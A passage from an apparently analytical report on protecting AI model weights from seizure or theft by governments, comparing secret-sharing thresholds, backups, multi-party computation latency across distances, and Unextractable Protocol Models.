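| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 | About 5 minutes |
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 3 | About 9 hours |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 4 | About 18 days |

If one state seizes any two hosts, only a threshold of three lets the owner rebuild the model while preventing the state from doing so. With a threshold of two, the state could rebuild it, and with a threshold of four, the owner could not.

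### The cryptographers who lost a key

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not decrypt the results of its online election because one of three trustees had permanently lost his private key. Each trustee had part of the key, and the system needed all three parts. According to the association's notice to members, reproduced in *When your security is too secure*, this requirement was meant to stop two trustees from colluding to read votes or determine the outcome.

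He was Moti Yung, who had helped develop the proactive refresh described earlier. The association had to repeat the election. It has since decided to require only two of three keys, and Yung resigned as a trustee, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). Two colluding trustees will now be able to read the votes, which the old rule prevented. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers had thought collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

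No government or attacker was involved, and the trustees were experts. This is only one case, but it shows that ordinary carelessness can defeat a scheme with no spare shares. The association could ask its members to vote again, but a model owner would have to pay for another training run.

### When hosts fail together

The percentages above hold only if hosts fail independently, and in the Gulf they did not. Suppose a two-of-three scheme has hosts in the Emirates, Bahrain and Switzerland, each up 99 percent of the time. If whatever stops the Emirati host always stops the Bahraini one too, both are down 1 percent of the time, and the Swiss share alone is not enough. The scheme is then unavailable for more than three and a half days a year, compared with less than three hours if the hosts failed independently, even though each host is equally reliable in both cases.

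Even this is optimistic, because an uptime figure describes outages that end. Some of the Gulf outages destroyed the data.

Hosts can share a risk without being neighbours. According to Markovic, the Emirates and Bahrain became targets because they host American bases. Three hosts in the example layout, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, are NATO members, and a large war involving them could similarly put all three at risk. If all three were destroyed, the Swiss and Singaporean shares would be too few to rebuild the model. Moving the Canadian share to Brazil, suggested earlier to limit the alliance's reach, would also help because three hosts would then be outside the war. Moving it to the Emirates would have been a poor choice in March 2026, though the stored model would have survived losing that one host.

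A sanctions order can affect hosts in more countries than a drone attack can. On the day it listed ATB, the Treasury also listed 42 subsidiaries of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, including banks in Kazakhstan, Ukraine, Belarus and Austria. Sanctions also block any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties, even if the Treasury has not named it. If one parent owned three of the five hosts, sanctions on that parent could leave the model's owner with two usable shares.

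The United States could also do this deliberately by putting three of the four foreign hosts on its sanctions list. It would gain no shares, but the American owner could not lawfully work with those three. The four foreign hosts could still rebuild the model without the owner if they were willing to defy Washington and could manage without American suppliers. The government would need a legal basis for this, and Britain or Canada would protest. But the ICC case shows Washington is willing to sanction officials of an institution in an allied country.

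### Why a running model needs more hosts

Three hosts can rebuild a stored model in the example layout, but multiplying shared numbers in the simplest way takes all five. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson published the basic protocol for computing on shares in 1988, and the first section gives a numerical example of how it multiplies.

The five hosts had the shares 62, 97, 41, 96 and 60 of the secret 37, modulo 101. To square the secret, each host squares its own share, which gives 6, 16, 65, 25 and 65. These squares are five points on a curve of the fourth degree. For hosts at points 1 to 5, its value at zero is:

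5 × 6 − 10 × 16 + 10 × 65 − 5 × 25 + 1 × 65 = 460

This is 56 modulo 101, and so is 37² = 1,369. If the fifth host is offline, its value of 65 is missing, and the answer could be any number from 0 to 100.

Putting the five squares together in one place would reveal the result, so each host splits its square into five new shares on a fresh random parabola, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each host then combines the five shares it holds using the multipliers 5, −10, 10, −5 and 1. This gives it a share of 56 on a new parabola, which it can use in the next multiplication.

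With a threshold of t, the basic protocol needs 2t − 1 hosts for each multiplication, so raising the threshold by one uses up two spare hosts instead of one. With a threshold of three, the owner would need seven hosts to keep the model running after losing any two. In the example layout, each of the five hosts is up 99 percent of the time, but all five are up together only 95.1 percent of the time. The live service would be down for about eighteen days a year, while the stored model would be unavailable for about five minutes.

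Donald Beaver's 1991 method reduces the problem. While all five hosts are online, they prepare shares of random numbers and of the products of those numbers. Any three hosts can later use this stock to multiply. The service can then continue through a short outage, but once the stock runs out, the three remaining hosts have to replace the missing two or switch to much slower cryptography. A stock meant to last a few hours would have been little help after the strikes in the Gulf.

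### A complete copy at home

The simplest protection is a complete backup in the owner's country. The AWS update quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* describes how backups worked for many of Amazon's customers in the Gulf. With a full copy in Virginia, an American owner could lose every foreign host to war or sanctions and still run its model.

But the US government could then get the whole model with one order to the owner or one successful break-in. The foreign shares remain safe from other governments, but those governments can also try to steal the copy in Virginia.

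An owner that trusts its own government might accept keeping a complete copy at home. It would then have much less reason to place shares abroad, since several sites inside the United States would protect it from fires and most break-ins. A complete home copy defeats the purpose of spreading shares across countries if the owner fears its own government.

The home country may also be the most dangerous place to store data, as it was for Ukraine. An invading army that captured a data centre with a readable backup of the weights would not need any of the shares.

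A compromise is to keep the complete file at home, encrypted, and divide the key among the five hosts. The failure of foreign hosts then can't destroy the terabytes of weights, and each host can cheaply keep its small piece of the key in two buildings in its own country. The owner still needs pieces from three hosts to decrypt the file, so sanctions on three of them could lock the owner out.

The owner could instead issue a sixth share and keep it at home, leaving the threshold at three. The model would then survive the loss of three hosts rather than two. But the United States could reach two shares and would need only one more, which Britain or Canada could supply. An owner worried about the alliance would first have to move the British and Canadian shares elsewhere.

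An owner that has withdrawn a model because it is too dangerous may want no backup. It would lose the model if three hosts burned down, but it might prefer that to a theft. A company that depends on the model for revenue would probably choose the home copy, even knowing that its government could take it.

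## Secure computation across an ocean: measured delay

An owner that wants to run its model without any country holding all of it needs multi-party computation (MPC). With MPC, the hosts have to wait for each other's messages thousands of times for every word of an answer. This waiting adds up to seconds per word if the hosts are in the same region, and minutes if they are in London and New York.

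### Where the messages come from

Hosts can add shared numbers without sending anything, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. Beaver's method shows what those messages contain.

Suppose two hosts have shares of the weight 37 and of an input, 3, modulo 101. They have also prepared shares of two random numbers, 20 and 2, and of their product, 40. Neither host knows any of these five numbers. Each subtracts its share of 20 from its share of 37, and its share of 2 from its share of 3, and sends both results to the other. Both hosts can now work out the differences, 17 and 1. These reveal nothing about 37 and 3, because 20 and 2 were random. The product of 37 and 3 is:

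40 + 17 × 2 + 1 × 20 + 17 × 1 = 111

This is 10 modulo 101. The hosts never see the 10, but each can calculate its share of that result without sending anything more, because it has the values 17 and 1 and shares of the other numbers.

One multiplication therefore takes one exchange of messages, called a round. Thousands of multiplications can share a round if none depends on another's result, which is why World's hosts can compare so many iris codes a second. The hosts have to compute a language model's layers in order, and each layer contains functions that they can only calculate as a long chain of steps.

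Softmax is one of the slowest operations. It turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to one, which the model uses to weigh how much each earlier word matters to the current one. *SecP-Tuning* (2025), a paper on adapting language models under MPC, describes how the MPC library CrypTen calculates it. Finding the largest of 128 scores takes seven stages of comparisons, and with 64-bit numbers each stage takes about seven rounds, for a total of 49. The exponential function takes eight more rounds, one for each of eight successive squarings. Division takes eight rounds for a first guess and 20 for ten corrections of two multiplications each. One softmax therefore takes 85 rounds, and a typical language model has one in every layer.

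### Rounds, distance and time

Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, estimate the total time with a formula that amounts to this:

time = rounds × round trip time + data sent ÷ bandwidth + computing time

The round trip time (RTT) is the time between sending a message to another host and receiving its reply. More bandwidth shortens the time spent sending data and better chips shorten the time spent computing, but the RTT depends mainly on distance. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second. London and New York are 5,570 km apart, so a round trip through fibre takes at least 11,140 ÷ 200,000 seconds, or 56 milliseconds (ms). Real cables take detours, and the equipment along the way adds a little more delay. Even light in a vacuum would need 37 ms, so no future cable can bring the RTT below that.

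Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, compared MPC systems at an RTT of 70 ms, which is realistic for this route. They ran BERT-Base, a 2018 language model with 110 million weights and 12 layers, on an input of 128 tokens. Both hosts were on one machine, and they calculated the network time from the number of rounds and the size of the messages. With the same bandwidth, Sigma took 1.3 seconds at an RTT of 0.02 ms and 33 seconds at 70 ms. An improved version of CrypTen took 5.2 seconds at 0.02 ms and 182 seconds at 70 ms.

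Only the RTT changed, so the extra time gives the number of rounds. Sigma's extra 31.7 seconds correspond to about 450 rounds, or 38 a layer. CrypTen's correspond to about 2,500, or 210 a layer. The same kind of calculation on Ma and colleagues' figures gives about 93 rounds a layer for FuseFSS, their improvement on Sigma. (Their figures imply about as many for Sigma itself, so the two papers may count rounds differently.)

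The table applies these counts to a hypothetical 80-layer chatbot. It shows only the time per token that the hosts spend waiting for messages to travel.

| System | Rounds per layer | Rounds for 80 layers | Wait at 0.5 ms | Wait at 4 ms | Wait at 70 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma, as Huang and colleagues ran it | 38 | 3,040 | 1.5 seconds | 12 seconds | 3.5 minutes |
| FuseFSS, from the figures of Ma and colleagues | 93 | 7,440 | 3.7 seconds | 30 seconds | 8.7 minutes |
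| CrypTen, as Huang and colleagues ran it | 210 | 16,800 | 8.4 seconds | 67 seconds | 20 minutes |

These waits may be up to twice as long as necessary. If two hosts send their messages at the same moment, each waits for only one crossing instead of a round trip. But half of the lowest figure is still almost two minutes per token.

A chatbot writes one token at a time because each token is part of the input for the next. At 3.5 minutes per token, a 300-token answer would take 17.5 hours. MPC across an ocean is much better suited to tasks that need only one pass through the model, such as deciding whether a document is fraudulent, because the model can process the whole document at once.

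The example layout would be slower still. New York and Singapore are about 15,300 km apart, so the RTT between them is at least 153 ms. When every host must take part in each multiplication, the slowest connection determines how long each round takes, and 3,040 rounds would take almost eight minutes.

### What researchers have run

*High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger groups of hosts, but only on image recognition. The table compares it with the other experiments. All of them assume semi-honest hosts, which follow the protocol but may try to learn from what they see. Protecting against hosts that cheat would take more time.

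| Experiment | Model and task | Hosts | RTT | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | BERT-Base reads 128 tokens | 2 | 70 ms, calculated | 33 seconds with Sigma |
| Ma and colleagues | BERT-Base reads 128 tokens | 2 | 4 ms, projected | 9.9 seconds |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B reads 64 tokens | 2 | No distance added | 10.6 seconds |
| Zhang and colleagues | VGG16 classifies an image | 63 | 40 ms, emulated | 8 minutes, plus 30 of preparation |
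| *SecP-Tuning* | One step of tuning RoBERTa-large on 512-token texts | 2, plus a trusted helper | 80 ms, emulated | 3.5 minutes |

Ma and colleagues label their 4 ms network "WAN", for wide-area network, but in that time a signal can travel at most 400 km through fibre and return, roughly the distance from London to Amsterdam. With a 70 ms delay and the same bandwidth, their formula would give about 84 seconds instead of 9.9. FuseFSS also treats the model's weights as public by default, because it is designed to hide the user's prompt from the hosts. It can be combined with secret weights, but the published times are weaker evidence for an owner who needs to keep the weights secret.

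Huang and colleagues also examined homomorphic encryption, which needs only one server and very little communication. They estimated that BERT-Base would take 149 seconds at any distance, which is faster than CrypTen at a 70 ms delay. But this arrangement encrypts only the user's input. The server holds the weights unencrypted, so an order to its operator would be enough to obtain the whole model.

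Zhang and colleagues reduce traffic by packing several secrets onto each curve, where ordinary Shamir sharing hides only one. One message can then replace several, but a smaller group of colluding hosts can learn something. With 21 hosts, packing four secrets together protects against seven colluding hosts, but packing eight protects against only three. With eight packed, the Five Eyes alliance would have enough shares to start learning about the weights if each of its five countries had one host.

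Packing also saves time only with many hosts. With 11 hosts, VGG16 took 262 seconds after the preparation, compared with 183 seconds under an earlier protocol without packing. With 31 hosts, packing 13 secrets cut the time from 462 seconds to 240. An owner could therefore use far more than five hosts, but it is hard to predict from this experiment how a language model would perform.

*SecP-Tuning* speeds up its tuning step partly by replacing softmax with an approximation that needs fewer rounds. This cut the time from 834 seconds to 211, but accuracy on a test of restaurant and shop reviews fell from 91.5 to 85.2 percent. The real time could be much longer than 211 seconds, because the emulation may not have slowed all of the traffic. The paper reports about 57 gigabytes (GB) of traffic for one step, which would take 75 minutes over the emulated connection of 100 megabits per second.

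*Private Vertical Federated Inference for Time-Series* (Fenaux, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports much longer delays for models that analyse sequences such as card payments. None of the models had more than 86 million weights, yet one calculation took 157 days when everything ran under MPC. Running most of the model outside MPC cut this to 8.6 seconds, with accuracy about 10 percent lower, but it lets the organisations running the model read those weights. That is acceptable for banks that want to hide their customers' payments from each other, but not for an owner who wants to hide the model.

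RoBERTa-large, with about 355 million weights, is the largest language model in these experiments with an intercontinental delay. A model with a trillion weights is about 2,800 times as large. It is about 125 times as large as Llama 3.1 8B, but Llama ran on two graphics processors with no distance between them.

The waiting time doesn't grow in proportion to model size, because a wider layer requires more multiplications but roughly the same number of communication rounds. The estimate of minutes per token therefore probably holds for a frontier model with about 80 layers. But computing time and traffic do grow with width, so nobody can infer the total time for such a model from an experiment with BERT.

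### Batching and preparation

The hosts can process many users' requests together, so that they share the same rounds. At 70 ms, Huang and colleagues found that processing 128 inputs at once let Sigma handle 25 times as many BERT-Base inputs an hour, and CrypTen 51 times as many. But each user waits longer. Sigma takes about 170 seconds to finish the batch, compared with 33 seconds for a single input. Batching would suit an owner who runs a large set of documents through a model overnight, but it would not help someone waiting for a chatbot's next word.

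The hosts can also do part of the work before a request arrives, as they do in Sigma and FuseFSS. Both use function secret sharing, in which each host receives a key that lets it calculate its part of a function, such as a comparison, with very few messages. That is why Sigma needs so many fewer rounds than CrypTen. But the hosts can use each key only once, and FuseFSS needs 160 GB of keys for Llama 3.1 8B to read 64 tokens. Transferring them costs $3.20 at the 2 cents per GB that Huang and colleagues take from Amazon's prices.

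The supply of keys can also run out. When Huang and colleagues tested Orca, Sigma's sister system, with a small image network, it handled about six images a second while it had keys and 0.4 a second once it had to wait for new ones.

A more serious problem is that the owner has to trust whoever makes the keys. Ma and colleagues assume a dealer, a separate party that prepares the random numbers and sends each host its part, and *SecP-Tuning* relies on a similar trusted third party. In the multiplication above, the dealer knows the random number, 20, and both hosts learn the difference, 17. If the dealer colludes with either host, they can add the two numbers to recover the weight, 37, and can recover every other weight the same way.

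Any count of the parties a state can reach must therefore include the dealer, even though it holds no share. If the American owner acts as the dealer and keeps its records, the United States can combine those records with what the American host sees and recover the model without any foreign share. The dealer can delete its records after each use, but the other parties can't check that it did. The hosts can instead prepare the random numbers among themselves, which removes the need for a dealer but takes more computing and more messages.

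### Moving the hosts closer together

An owner can shorten the wait most by choosing neighbouring countries. Basel in Switzerland, Mulhouse in France and Freiburg in Germany are within about 50 km of one another. Over that distance the RTT can be as low as 0.5 ms. The wait for the 80-layer model would then be between 1.5 and 8.4 seconds per token, which is too slow for conversation but fast enough for generating a short report.

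With three hosts, though, the simple method of multiplication allows a threshold of only two. France and Germany are both in the EU, so under the e-Evidence Regulation a single judge might be able to obtain both shares, which would be enough to rebuild the model. Beaver's method allows a threshold of three, but then losing any one host stops the service, and also destroys the model unless a backup exists.

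Singapore, Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia are about as close together. All three are outside the Five Eyes and the EU, so this may be the best combination of short distances and separate governments. But the three countries have a mutual legal assistance treaty through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The US export rule of November 2026 also requires a licence to send certain advanced AI chips to any of the three, unless the recipient has an American parent company, so the United States could decide whether an independent host gets its hardware. Hosts this close together could also all fail in the same war or power cut.

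Spreading only a key avoids almost all the delay, because the hosts send their shares once, which takes well under a second even between continents. But the whole model is then in one data centre for as long as it runs, which for a popular service is all the time.

### Unextractable Protocol Models

A different design is faster but provides weaker secrecy. In Unextractable Protocol Models, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, each participant holds some of the model's real weights instead of secret shares, runs that part of the model, and passes the result to the next participant. To stop a thief from collecting the parts one by one, the participants keep changing them in ways that cancel out across the whole model.

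Suppose the first participant multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The participants then pick a random number, say 2. The first doubles its weight to 12 and the second halves its weight to 2.5, so together they still multiply by 30. A thief who copied the 6 before the change and the 2.5 after it gets a model that multiplies by 15. In a real model the weights form large matrices, and the random number is replaced by a random matrix, which the next participant must be able to reverse.

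This resembles the proactive refresh of secret shares, but it adds far less delay during live use because the participants don't compute on shares. Each token passes through each participant once. With five hosts in a ring and 35 ms per crossing, the messages for one token take 175 ms, compared with 3.5 minutes for Sigma in the table. The messages for a 300-token answer would take less than a minute.

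The researchers tested the design on two small language models, with half a billion and one billion weights. Changing the weights every 30 seconds added 3 percent to the time for an answer, 0.1 percent to the traffic and 10 percent to the memory needed. The changes added 1.6 percent to training time. After 10,000 changes, or about three and a half days of use at that rate, the models predicted text practically as well as before when they stored each weight with 32 bits. Rounding errors build up faster and need extra control when weights are stored with fewer bits, as is common in commercial services.

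The design doesn't stop a thief who gets all the parts from the same moment. In the example, 12 and 2.5 together make a working model. Frequent changes to the weights make this theft harder over a network. If a trillion-weight model at two bytes a weight is split into five equal parts, each part is 400 GB and takes more than five minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. By then the weights have changed ten times. But an intruder who controls the machines could save a copy on each of them at the same second and send the copies out later. Cooperating governments could also seize all the machines at once.

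The participants must also delete the random matrices after each change. A thief who knows that the factor was 2 can turn the 2.5 back into 5 and match it with the stolen 6. As with refreshed shares, nobody can verify the deletion from outside.

Even parts that don't match are useful to a thief, unlike secret shares below the threshold. When the researchers tried to repair a model assembled from parts of different ages, the extra training took at least 60 percent of the text needed to train the model from scratch. A thief might therefore save up to 40 percent of the training, which could be worth a large sum for a frontier model. That figure comes from attacks the researchers tried on small models, and a better attack might save more, whereas a mathematical proof rules out any such attack on Shamir's scheme.

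The participants also see the data that pass through their part of the model, which may reveal a lot about the user's prompt. Every part is necessary, so losing one host stops the model unless someone else has a current copy of that host's part.

In the example layout, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada would together have three of the five parts, or about three fifths of the model's real weights. They would have to train replacements for the rest, whereas secret shares with a threshold of three would give them the complete model. Training the replacements might take months or only weeks. The published tests don't settle which, because they involved repairing mismatched parts instead of replacing missing ones.
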